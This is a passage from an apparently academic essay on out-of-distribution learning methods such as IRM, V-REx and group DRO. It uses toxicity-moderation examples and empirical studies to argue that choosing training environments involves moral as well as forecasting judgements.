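The other two objectives also depend on the partition, though less sharply. With squared error loss and a split by forum, V-REx gives the identity mention a weight of $0.15/(1 + \beta/200)$ and leaves the weight on length at 0.15. The identity weight is half its ERM value at $\beta = 200$ and approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. Group DRO minimizes the risk in forum 2, where labels are harder to predict, so it uses that forum's weight of 0.10. The table shows each method's prediction for a short comment that mentions an identity.

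| Method | Split by forum | Split by year |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (ignores the split) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| IRM | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| V-REx with $\beta = 200$ | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| Group DRO | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If the moderator removes comments that score above 0.50, then under every special objective this comment stays up when the company splits the data by forum and comes down when it splits the data by year.

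Swapping "forum" with "year" and "identity" with "length" leaves every number in the example unchanged, so no statistic computed from the data can favour one split over the other. The two IRM rules are also equally accurate, since each errs on 35% of the pooled comments, but they make different errors. Of every 1,000 comments, 175 are civil and mention an identity. The rule from the split by year removes all 175, while the rule from the split by forum removes 50 of them, along with 125 civil comments that are long but mention no identity.

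The company also cannot avoid the choice by using both variables. With four environments, one for each forum in each year, both features vary, so IRM predicts 0.50 for every comment. Lopez-Paz warns of the same problem in a method he sketches for language models, which involves posing a question in many contexts and keeping only what the answers share. With too many contexts, the answers may share nothing.

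In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues present IRM as a way to discover unknown invariances, in contrast to techniques such as data augmentation, which enforce known ones. That description fits the example, since the company chose only to split the data by forum and never told the model to ignore identities. The split implies a more general rule, that a feature should not count if its link with the label differs between forums, and the data determine which features the rule removes. Because a company could adopt this rule without foreseeing what it would remove, it has reason to check, and failing to foresee the result would hardly be an excuse.

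### Features that will not last and features that should not count

Researchers use the word "spurious" in several senses, which complicates the reply a defender of invariance might give, that the discarded features are spurious and a model is better off without them. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined what 287 papers found wrong with the correlations they called spurious. In 126 papers, the correlation would not generalize to new data, and in 104 it was irrelevant to the task. 80 papers called it harmful, and 53 objected that a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 used a causal definition, although in statistics a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal.

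In many cases, all the complaints apply to the same correlation. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token that technicians place on patients before an X-ray. The token is irrelevant to the disease, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would use it for a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. In toxicity detection, only some of the complaints apply. Minorities are frequent targets of online abuse, so the link between mentioning them and toxicity is stable, but a model that uses the link will penalize innocent mentions. A stable correlation can also reflect an existing inequality, as when an image generator asked for a "CEO" returns mostly men.

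Bell and Wang conclude that a researcher who puts one of these complaints ahead of another makes a value-laden decision. They don't apply this to partitions, but two of their complaints correspond to the two meanings in the moderator example. The complaint that a correlation will not generalize corresponds to the meaning that a feature will not last, and the complaint that it is harmful corresponds to the meaning that a feature should not count. The table shows how the two meanings combine.

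| | Should count | Should not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Same link with the label in every environment** | Direct insults: IRM keeps them | A prejudice that annotators share everywhere: IRM keeps it |
| **Link varies between environments** | Mockery, which does more harm on a forum for bereaved parents than on a boxing forum: IRM drops it | An identity mention that only hostile forums penalize: IRM drops it |

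IRM's criterion separates the rows, but the moral question is about the columns. They give the same answer only for insults and for the hostile forums.

Suppose annotators everywhere share a slight prejudice against comments that mention a certain religion, so $c$ is 0.15 in both forums and both years. Comments that mention the religion then have a toxic rate of 0.65 in every environment, and IRM keeps the feature under either split. Adding more forums will not help unless the annotators on at least one of them lack the prejudice. The company would have to look for such annotators, and it would only do so if it already suspected that the link was a prejudice.

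The opposite case keeps the original numbers but lets $z$ stand for mockery instead of an identity mention. When the data are split by forum, IRM drops mockery for the same reason as before. Dropping the identity mention looked like a protection against bias, but dropping mockery means the moderator will overlook cruelty towards bereaved parents because boxing fans mind it less. No calculation on the data could distinguish the two cases, since the data are identical.

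The company could respond by giving the model the forum as an input, so that it can weigh mockery differently on each one. But IRM's condition compares only values of the representation that occur in both environments. If the representation includes the forum, no value occurs in both, so the condition constrains nothing. The model would also have no basis for weighing mockery on a new forum. Anyone who thinks a consideration can properly matter more in one setting than in another, as moral particularists do, will regard this as a fault in the criterion rather than the data.

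### Circumstances and effort

Some researchers openly use environments to mark which features should not count. In an appendix on fairness, *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) equates environment-specific features with sensitive attributes such as race, gender and age, and invariant features with relevant, merit-based ones such as a job applicant's qualifications or a borrower's financial stability. Few people would dispute this moral judgement. The weak point is the assumption that whatever stays stable across groups is relevant. Going by the table above, a prejudice against a hobby or a postcode could be just as stable as the value of a qualification.

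The economist John Roemer's theory of equality of opportunity similarly divides the causes of how well a person does into *circumstances*, such as their parents' income, for which nobody should hold them responsible, and *effort*, for which they are responsible. People with the same circumstances form a type. Opportunities are equal when people who make the same degree of effort do equally well, whatever their type.

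This is close in form to IRM across groups, with types as the environments and effort as the representation, but it differs in two important ways. First, Roemer does not infer the list of circumstances from the data. The theory's moral content enters through the partition into types, because a society has to decide what to hold people responsible for, and societies that disagree about this will list different circumstances and so define different types.

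The second difference is in what counts as the same effort. Roemer compares people by their rank within their own type, because circumstances also affect how hard people try. Suppose ten hours of study a week puts one student in the top tenth of her type and another in the middle of his. On Roemer's view, she has made the greater effort. A representation built on hours of study would treat the two students alike, and it could satisfy IRM as long as ten hours predicted the same result in both types. So two people who agree on the partition can still disagree about which cases within it are alike.

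### The reply that environments are recorded facts

The best reply to this argument is that environments are facts and choosing among them is a matter of forecasting. Forums and years exist regardless of anyone's moral views. A company that plans to open new forums should split its data by forum, because it needs a model that works on forums it hasn't seen. If it plans to run the same forums for another five years, it should split by year. On this view, the example shows only that different plans require different models.

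The reply has some force in this example. Suppose the company opens a third forum, where length matters as much on average as before and an identity mention has strength $c$. With squared error, the ERM rule has a risk of $0.25 - 0.3c$ there, and the length rule has a risk of 0.2275 whatever $c$ is. Dropping identity therefore improves the predictions if $c$ is below 0.075 and makes them worse if it is above. Whether $c$ is below 0.075 is a factual question, and the company could answer it with a sample of labelled comments from similar forums. Creager and colleagues, whose method infers environments from the data, similarly suggest making a choice within that method by using validation data that show the kind of shift expected at test time.

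Lopez-Paz gives a more philosophical defence. In Nozick's account, nobody can know in advance which transformations are admissible, but scientists learn this as they go. Physicists once regarded an object's length as objective. Relativity showed that length depends on the observer's motion and that only a combination of space and time stays the same, so physicists revised both the list of admissible transformations and the list of objective properties. If environments work like this, a poor choice of partition is a mistake that further evidence will correct.

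This is the wrong kind of evidence for a value judgement, however. If annotators on the third forum dislike a religion and $c$ is 0.20 there, the ERM rule will match their labels better than the length rule does, because it reproduces the dislike. The forecast was right, but that does not show whether the moderator should remove those comments. If a physical theory makes a false prediction, the theory or an assumption behind the prediction is wrong, but a moderator who disagrees with the annotators may be right about the comment.

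Changes over time raise the same difficulty. Lopez-Paz advises against using time slices as environments for a model that keeps learning from new data, because the model would discard new patterns as non-invariant. He suggests using unrelated groups of users instead. This is sensible when new patterns reflect new facts about the world. But suppose annotators in the second year label a word toxic that they let pass in the first. They may have learned that it is a slur, or joined a campaign against an unpopular group. The labels could look the same either way. Forecasting can at most identify which change will last, and the unjust change may last longer.

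Someone must also decide whose forecast to use. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, want every claim about fairness to come with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They propose that developers, activists, journalists and affected groups each assemble a set of test examples reflecting their own interests, which may conflict. A system then passes or fails each set, which gives the parties concrete results to argue about. They present this as a way to test models, but the same question applies to a company's training data. People who are often the target of abuse and people whose posts moderators often remove could agree on every forecast about next year's comments and still want the company to guard against different failures.

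### Which claim survives

Not every partition is a moral choice. Koh and colleagues treat each wildlife camera as an environment, and nobody has a moral stake in whether a model ignores the shrubs in front of a camera. The forecasting reply fully justifies that partition. The argument also doesn't apply to a partition that a company uses only to report error rates for each forum, because the argument's first step concerns what a training objective does with a partition, and reporting error rates doesn't make the model discount anything.

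The argument still supports a narrower claim, that training with a partition in value-laden prediction needs a moral justification as well as a forecast. The justification can be as short as "We split by forum because a civil comment should not be removed for mentioning a religion," which many people would accept. But it has to cover every feature the objective will discount, including those the company didn't have in mind. The company can find many of these before training by comparing how strongly each feature it can measure predicts the label in each environment. For each feature whose link to the label varies, it can then ask whether two comments that differ only in that feature deserve the same verdict.

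The answers may conflict. If identity mentions and mockery both vary between forums, a split by forum will remove both, but the company probably wants to remove only identity mentions. It then has a reason to leave the partition unchanged and address identity mentions directly, for example through data augmentation.

Ordinary training also needs a justification. In the example, ERM predicts a 0.20 chance that a short comment is toxic if it doesn't mention an identity and a 0.50 chance if it does. A company that doesn't divide its data lets the mention add 30 percentage points because that is how much it counted for the average annotator. Whether it should count that much is the same moral question, and the company answers it by pooling the comments, without considering it.

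## Whether the invariance penalty finds the invariant predictor

The comment example had two yes-or-no features and known probabilities, so finding the invariant predictor only required checking 15 representations. A network trained on real text has to find it by minimizing a penalty, with limited data from a few environments. If it fails, a company that splits its comments by forum to keep the model from relying on identity mentions may still get a model that relies on them.

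### More features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse IRM on data with a simple structure. Each case has a label $y$, which is 1 or −1, and two sets of features drawn from normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The $d_c$ features in $z_c$ are invariant, because $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment. The $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are environmental, because $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between environments. The model receives a mixture of the two sets and could in principle recover every feature from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective and not from a small sample.

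For linear mixtures and linear representations, leaving aside degenerate cases, IRM provably finds the best predictor based on invariant features if the number of training environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$. If $E$ is $d_e$ or less, IRM's solution relies on environmental features.

In an invented example, a moderator has three scores for each comment, which measure insults, identity mentions and capital letters. Every score has variance 1, half of the comments are toxic, and a score that averages $m$ on toxic comments averages $-m$ on civil ones. For insults, $m$ is 1 on every forum. For identity mentions, $m$ is 2 on forum 1 and 1 on forum 2, and for capital letters these values are swapped.

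Identity mentions and capital letters each predict toxicity differently on the two forums, so IRM ought to drop them. But their sum has an $m$ of 3 and a variance of 2 on both forums, so it predicts toxicity the same way on each. The table gives error rates for three rules that all satisfy IRM's condition on these forums. On the new forum, people mention identities and use capitals mostly in civil comments, and $m$ is −1 for each feature.

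| Rule based on | Forums 1 and 2 | New forum |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Identity mentions plus capitals | 1.7% | 92.1% |
| Insults, and identity mentions plus capitals | 1.0% | 80.3% |

IRM looks for the most accurate invariant predictor, so it picks the last rule. A linear model trained with ERM on equal amounts of data from the two forums learns the same rule. Group DRO and V-REx pick it too, since it has the lowest average risk and equal risk on both forums.

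Suppose we add a third forum, where $m$ is 1 for identity mentions and 0 for capitals. If the model gives the two scores weights $a$ and $b$, their weighted sum has an $m$ of $2a+b$, $a+2b$ and $a$ on the three forums. These are equal only if both weights are zero, which leaves insults as the only usable feature. In general, the first environment sets the value the others must match, and each further environment rules out one combination of environmental features. With $E \le d_e$ environments, $d_e + 1 - E$ independent combinations remain.

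The threshold is close to the one in the original IRM paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, which required more than 910 environments for 1,000 features and a representation of rank 100. If the other 900 features are environmental, Rosenfeld and colleagues require more than 900 environments. They also prove that fewer are not enough, which the IRM paper did not. The two thresholds differ much more for photographs, because Rosenfeld and colleagues count only the underlying features, which are far fewer than the pixels.

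### A network that recognizes its training environments

With a linear representation, enough environments rule out every misleading combination of features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this does not hold for nonlinear representations. They construct one that almost perfectly satisfies the penalty but behaves like ERM in new conditions.

Suppose there are 1,000 environmental features, each with variance 1. In that many dimensions, nearly every case lies about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ units from the average for its label and environment. Now suppose a ball of radius 39 surrounds each average. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses the weights that ERM would have learned.

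Fewer than one training case in ten trillion falls outside the balls, so no realistic dataset could distinguish this model from the ideal one. But if the averages in a new environment are 40 units from all the old ones, a typical new case is about 51 units from the nearest old average. Nearly all new cases then fall outside the balls, where the model is the same as ERM. If the links between environmental features and the label also reverse strongly enough, the error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

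The theorem proves that such a model exists and can score better than the ideal one, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorize them. Forums devoted to different topics might well overlap just as little. Training environments that covered every possibility would prevent the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM would then do just as well.

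### Errors that cancel in IRMv1

The full IRM condition compares the average label across environments at every value of the representation. IRMv1 only checks whether scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the risk. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass this weaker test without being invariant, even in a problem almost identical to Colored MNIST.

They reduce each picture to two signals, shape and colour, each pointing to a label of 1 or −1. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error. The table gives each method's output when shape points to 1, and its risk in each environment. The IRMv1 row is for an extremely large $\lambda$.

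| Method | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Training risks | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, and does worse on the test. (Kamath and colleagues report a test risk of 0.28 for ERM, but the outputs they list give 0.30.)

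To see how this can happen, let $a$ be the output when both signals point to 1, and $b$ the output when shape points to 1 and colour to −1. The outputs for the opposite cases are $-a$ and $-b$. If colour is wrong in a share $\beta$ of cases, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$a^2(0.9-0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1+0.8\beta) = a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1)$$

Both sides of the equation are linear in $\beta$, so if it holds for two values of $\beta$, it holds for all of them. More environments of this kind therefore add no information. The equation has four solutions. One always predicts zero, and another is the invariant predictor, with $a = b = 0.8$. The other two have outputs of 0.96 and 0.29, in opposite orders, and neither is invariant.

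In the solution that IRMv1 found, the predictor outputs 0.29 in both training environments when shape points to 1 and colour disagrees. This is too low, because the average label in those cases is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. Its output of 0.96 when the signals agree is slightly too high. Scaling all the outputs up would correct the first error and worsen the second, and these effects cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero. IRMv1 selects this solution because it has the lowest training risk of the four. Increasing $\lambda$ only makes the model rely more on colour.

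With a cut-off of zero, all three predictors in the table classify by shape alone, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in confidence. That difference still matters to a moderator who removes only the comments that the model flags with high confidence.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks under these conditions, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly on the test. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 beat ERM easily, so the failure depends on how strong the shape and colour signals are.

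### Choosing between invariant predictors

Some results are more favourable to the full IRM problem. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a solution to this problem minimizes the highest risk over all environments, including those not used in training. But Kamath and colleagues show that this isn't true in general, even if the training environments reveal exactly the right invariances.

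In the example, two features can each be −1, 0 or 1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times that feature in every environment. No invariant predictor can use both. The first feature is zero a third of the time in every environment, but the second can be zero almost never in one environment and almost always in another. Predicting 0.3 times the first feature gives a risk of 0.47 in every environment. Predicting 0.3 times the second gives a risk that ranges from about 0.455, when that feature is rarely zero, to 0.50, which is no better than always predicting zero.

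If the second feature is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM chooses the second rule, whose worst-case risk is higher. The better rule is also an invariant predictor, so the example doesn't show that ERM is better than IRM. A list of known slurs could cause the same problem for a moderator. The slurs might predict toxicity equally well on every forum, but members of a new forum might rarely use them and insult each other in other words.

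### Small samples and memorized data

The results so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, chance makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which shape mispredicts the label 25% of the time and colour mispredicts it 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the environment. With these exact figures, the IRMv1 condition leads to the right predictor. When they change the figures by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might, the only predictor that satisfies the condition exactly always outputs zero.

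A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making $\lambda$ as large as possible, because IRMv1 may then learn nothing. The largest safe value of $\lambda$ depends on the amount of data.

A large network can also make the penalty useless by fitting every training example. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the label times the model's output. Each example then contributes

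$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

to the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 and the contribution is −0.24. At a margin of 10, they are about 0.00005 and −0.0005. If every example in an environment has a margin of 10, the penalty is only about 0.002 even with $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

A network could reach these margins by relying on either shape or colour and memorizing the examples where that feature is wrong. Either way, it would have almost no risk and almost no gradient in every environment, so the penalty would not favour relying on shape. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) credits earlier work with observing that IRMv1 cannot distinguish between solutions with zero loss. It adds that, for linear models that can separate the training data, the penalty favours large margins, which the model can achieve without becoming any more invariant.

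Using the full IRM condition would not help. If a model's output equals the label on every training example, the average label at each output is the same in every environment, however many there are. The penalty is informative only while the model still gets some training examples wrong or is unsure about them. Early stopping or strong regularization can keep the model in that state, as with group DRO, but then the result depends on when the developer stops training.

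### Repairs to IRM

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace IRMv1's failure to the indirect way it compares environments. It requires each environment's gradient to be zero separately, in the hope that this will make the environments agree. They propose comparing the environments directly, and reversing the condition. IRM requires the average label to be the same for a given output, while their method, MRI, requires the average output to be the same for a given label. Its practical version, MRI-v1, requires

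$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[f(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X)\,Y]$$

for every pair of training environments $e$ and $e'$.

In the example with shape and colour, this average is $a(0.9-\beta) + b(\beta-0.1)$, which is the same for two values of $\beta$ only if $a = b$. That rules out both misleading solutions, and the lowest training risk among the remaining predictors is at 0.8. For a linear model, the condition is also linear in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

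Huh and Baidya's repair assumes that each label has the same frequency in every environment, which is unlikely for toxicity on different forums. Suppose labels are coded as 1 for toxic and −1 for civil, and a score averages 1 on toxic comments and −3 on civil ones everywhere. The average of score times label is then 2.8 on a forum where 10% of comments are toxic and 2.4 where 30% are, so MRI-v1 would penalize the score although its behaviour had not changed. Their guarantee for linear problems, like Rosenfeld and colleagues', also requires more environments than spurious features. A model that has memorized its training data meets the condition automatically, because its score equals the label and the label times itself is always 1.

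Other researchers have kept IRM's condition and changed the training. *IRM games* trains a separate classifier for each environment on a shared representation and averages them to form the final model. The aim is a point where changing any one classifier alone would not improve predictions in its environment. Information-bottleneck methods add a limit on how much information the representation carries, on the assumption that the model can do without the misleading features. That assumption fails in the example with three scores, because the sum of identity mentions and capitals is a single number, like the insult score, and is much more accurate on the training forums.

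Penalties on differences in risk between environments, such as V-REx's, still depend on label noise being equal in every environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption to prove that, in linear regression, the most accurate predictor with equal risk in every environment uses the true causal weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their negative results to this family of penalties.

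### How many environments are enough

The number of environments a method needs depends on what one assumes about them. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments can reveal every invariance of a whole family if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters. If the probabilities merely vary continuously, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover. The two-environment result applies only to full IRM. For IRMv1's condition, their proof needs a continuous range of environments.

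Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that the training environments are a random sample from a population of environments, and that at least one available model has reasonably low error on all of them. They avoid assumptions about how environments are related. They want a model whose error is below a threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, in nearly every environment in the population, which is a more modest goal than invariance.

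The number of environments this requires depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, $d$. The models *shatter* a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some model has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ throughout the first part and above $\tau$ throughout the second, where $\alpha$ is a chosen margin. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the models can shatter. When $d$ is large, a model can do well in many environments and still fail in others, so success in the training environments is weak evidence about new ones.

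Dwork and colleagues prove that with $n$ training environments, the share of environments where the learned model's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most about $d/n$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $d$ depends on the model class and the environments. They also construct cases where no method can do much better, and where keeping the share below 5% takes at least $1.25d$ environments (125 if $d$ is 100). For a fixed margin, $d$ is at most proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility. A linear classifier's VC dimension is one more than its number of features, so thousands of features could require thousands of environments. If all the environments are similar, however, $d$ is 1 and very few are enough. Calculating $d$ is usually hard, so a developer may not know which case applies.

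The method behind this guarantee minimizes the highest error among the training environments, as group DRO does, and has no invariance penalty. Dwork and colleagues also show that ERM can fail at the same task, because it minimizes average error and may produce a model that misses the threshold in half of the environments.

### A moderator with five forums

A company with five forums falls far short of the linear threshold. If 1,000 features of a comment have links to toxicity that vary between forums, and the other conditions in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model hold, then 996 independent combinations of those features satisfy IRM's condition. This count depends on how many features the model can combine, not on the size of its vocabulary. But even with only a few hundred such features, most of the independent combinations would still satisfy the condition.

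The company could create more environments by splitting each forum by month, which would give 60 over a year. The extra environments help only if the links between features and labels change from month to month in new ways, because otherwise a spurious feature can still look invariant, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Each environment would also contain less data, so chance differences between environments would push the model harder to discard useful features.

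This weakens the connection between the partition a company chooses and the moral rule it wants to follow. In the example with three scores, the company could split its data by forum because identity mentions predict toxicity differently on each. IRM would satisfy its own condition and still return a rule that weights an identity mention one and a half times as heavily as an insult. So the company can't assume that the model ignores identities just because the training data were split in a way that should have that effect. The company can check by changing only the identity mentioned in a set of civil comments and comparing the scores before and after.

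## Whether the objectives help on toxicity, income and preference data

Adragna and colleagues tried IRM on almost the same problem the forum company faces. They used real comments from Civil Comments to test whether IRM could keep a moderator from treating the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity.

About 450,000 of those comments also have labels for the identities they discuss. Adragna and colleagues used these labels to choose four identities that a fair moderator should not penalize: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and neurodiverse. They created the last two categories by combining labels. "Neurodiverse", for example, combines mental illness with learning and intellectual disabilities.

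Adragna and colleagues also built the environments. In each one, half of the comments were toxic and half were about the chosen identity. They made 20% of the comments in the first training environment either civil and about the identity or toxic and about something else. That share was 10% in the second training environment and 90% in the test environment, the same figures as for colour in Colored MNIST. A moderator that flagged every comment about the identity and no others would be right 80% and 90% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test.

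The ERM and IRM models were both linear classifiers. Their input was a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained language model computes to represent a comment's meaning. The table gives averages over ten runs. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in false positive rate and false negative rate between comments about the identity and other comments.

| Identity | Training accuracy (%), ERM / IRM | Test accuracy (%), ERM / IRM | Equalized-odds gap in the test (points), ERM / IRM |
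|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 / 80.6 | 48.2 / 58.1 | 49.6 / 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 / 81.1 | 48.6 / 57.0 | 48.8 / 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 / 78.7 | 55.7 / 60.5 | 38.2 / 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 / 80.3 | 63.0 / 62.5 | 26.9 / 25.0 |

The training figures come from held-out comments in the training environments. For the first three identities, IRM was 5 to 10 points more accurate than ERM in the test and had a much smaller gap. IRM made almost no difference for neurodiversity.

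These gains are modest. Half of the test comments are toxic, so random guessing would score 50%, and IRM's best result is 62.5%. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that ignored identity could reach about 80%, based on a similar classifier's score of 80.3% on comments that mention no identity. For the first three identities, IRM closed between a fifth and a third of the gap between ERM and that estimate.

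A further experiment suggests that the gains come from relying less on identity. Adragna and colleagues gave both models an extra input stating whether the comment was about the identity, so neither had to infer this from the text. ERM's test accuracy fell by 12 points on average and IRM's by about 3. With this input, IRM also beat ERM on neurodiversity, 56.8% to 47.0%. The two probably tied earlier because neurodiversity is hard to detect in an embedding, which had kept ERM from relying on it.

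The conditions favoured IRM in two ways. First, Adragna and colleagues chose both models' settings partly by their accuracy in the test environment, which a company could not do. On the training environments alone, ERM looked better for every identity. Second, they created correlations between identity and toxicity that were far stronger than any real forum is likely to have. Among comments about Black people, 80% and 90% are toxic in the training environments and 10% in the test environment, compared with about 28% in the full dataset. Among all other comments in the test environment, 90% are toxic. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

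### A moderator that relies on comment length

Adragna and colleagues concluded that the IRM model probably relied on comment length from a test with a simpler kind of embedding, in which each word has its own list of numbers. One version adds up the lists for all the words in a comment, and the other averages them. The two results differ only by a scale factor, so they should represent the same meaning, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. Both models again received the extra input about identity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four identities.

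| Embedding | Training, ERM / IRM | Test, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the words (includes length) | 84.5 / 80.0 | 56.5 / 62.3 |
| Average of the words (excludes length) | 85.1 / 50.0 | 12.0 / 50.0 |

Without length, ERM relied almost entirely on identity, and IRM did no better than guessing even on the training environments.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate length, because averaging also shrinks the numbers that represent the text, by a factor of 50 for a 50-word comment, while the identity input stays the same size. Training penalized large weights in both models, which made small inputs harder to use. This may partly explain why IRM found nothing, since it would be surprising if a comment's words contained no steady evidence of toxicity. The embeddings in the main experiment were also averages over a comment's words, though of a more complex kind, so the main model may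 have relied on something other than length.

If IRM did rely on comment length, the moderator would be nearly invariant for a reason unrelated to toxicity. Its equalized-odds gap would be small because length has little to do with identity, and even a moderator that decided by coin toss would have a gap of zero. A small gap therefore shows only that errors fall evenly across groups. Someone whose civil comment is removed because of its length still has reason to complain, even if this happens equally often in every group.

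Such a moderator would also pass a check that swaps one identity for another in a civil comment, because the swap barely changes the comment's length. The company would need a second check, such as adding or cutting a few harmless sentences, and more generally one check for every irrelevant feature it can think of.

### The worst group in Civil Comments

The WILDS version of Civil Comments keeps the comments at their natural frequencies, so it tests the objectives without a built-in reversal. Koh and colleagues grouped the comments by eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white), some of which merge smaller categories so that each group is large enough to measure. Splitting each identity into toxic and civil comments gives 16 overlapping groups, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy on any group.

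This measure includes two value judgements. It treats removing a civil comment and leaving up a toxic one as equally bad, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. It also counts a comment as toxic only if most of its annotators called it toxic, so a minority's objections don't affect the score.

The worst group is often the one a critic of automated moderation would expect. A simple classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) did worst on civil comments that mention Black people, classifying 44.0% correctly and wrongly flagging the rest. Its accuracy on civil comments that mention Muslims was 60.1%.

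In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ERM had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared on this dataset but the lowest accuracy on the worst group. The paper's own method, Fish, which favours model updates that help in several environments at once, beat the best of the other methods by 4% on the worst group, with an average accuracy close to ERM's. So special objectives can help here, at least when the developer knows which identities each training comment mentions. Koh and colleagues also ran group DRO with 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, and it performed about as well as with fewer groups.

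The evidence for IRM and V-REx is weaker. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reduced the dataset to four groups, defined by toxicity and whether a comment mentions Black people, and also made a version with two artificial environments. ERM was competitive with both methods, and its worst-group accuracy was higher than IRM's in both versions, by 0.6 to 8.9 points. The paper also flipped some labels at random to imitate annotation errors. With a quarter flipped, worst-group accuracy fell to 50–56% for both ERM and IRM, so the choice of objective mattered less than label quality.

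### Income, employment and causal features

Unlike toxicity, income and employment are recorded facts, and researchers know a good deal about what causes them. If models that predict from causes generalize better, the advantage should be visible in this kind of data.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, including predicting a person's income, unemployment, poverty, voting and diabetes. They took the environments from earlier benchmarks, whose designers had divided the data by characteristics such as region for income and race for diabetes. For each task, they consulted existing research and sorted the features into overlapping sets:

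- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to affect them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of those, plus any that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- *Anti-causal* features are effects of the outcome, as high blood pressure can be an effect of diabetes.

Of the 23 features in the income data, 4 are causal, 15 are arguably causal and 3 are anti-causal.

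In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the familiar and the new environments. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new environment. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome. Five tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five.

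In the eight tasks with several training environments, neither IRM nor REx beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

Nastl and Hardt admit that they probably misclassified some features, so they checked how much this could matter. They left out one causal feature at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random sets of features for each task. The full set of features remained the best choice in every task except predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. In that task, leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in new environments, although that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome. They suggest that the full set generally does best because, if the environments differ only by covariate shift, a good model of all the features will already be close to the best predictor in each of them.

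### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features Nastl and Hardt call causal lack the stable relation to the outcome that causes should have. In the income data, race and place of birth are among the causal features, yet their relation to income changes a lot between environments, while many non-causal features have a stable relation to it. Either the classification is wrong or some unrecorded factor affects both the features and the outcome. The experiment would then show that its datasets do not meet the assumptions of the causal theory. Nastl and Hardt make much the same point when they say they are challenging how realistic those assumptions are.

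Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case in which the causal model wins:

$$y = ax + s\, b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

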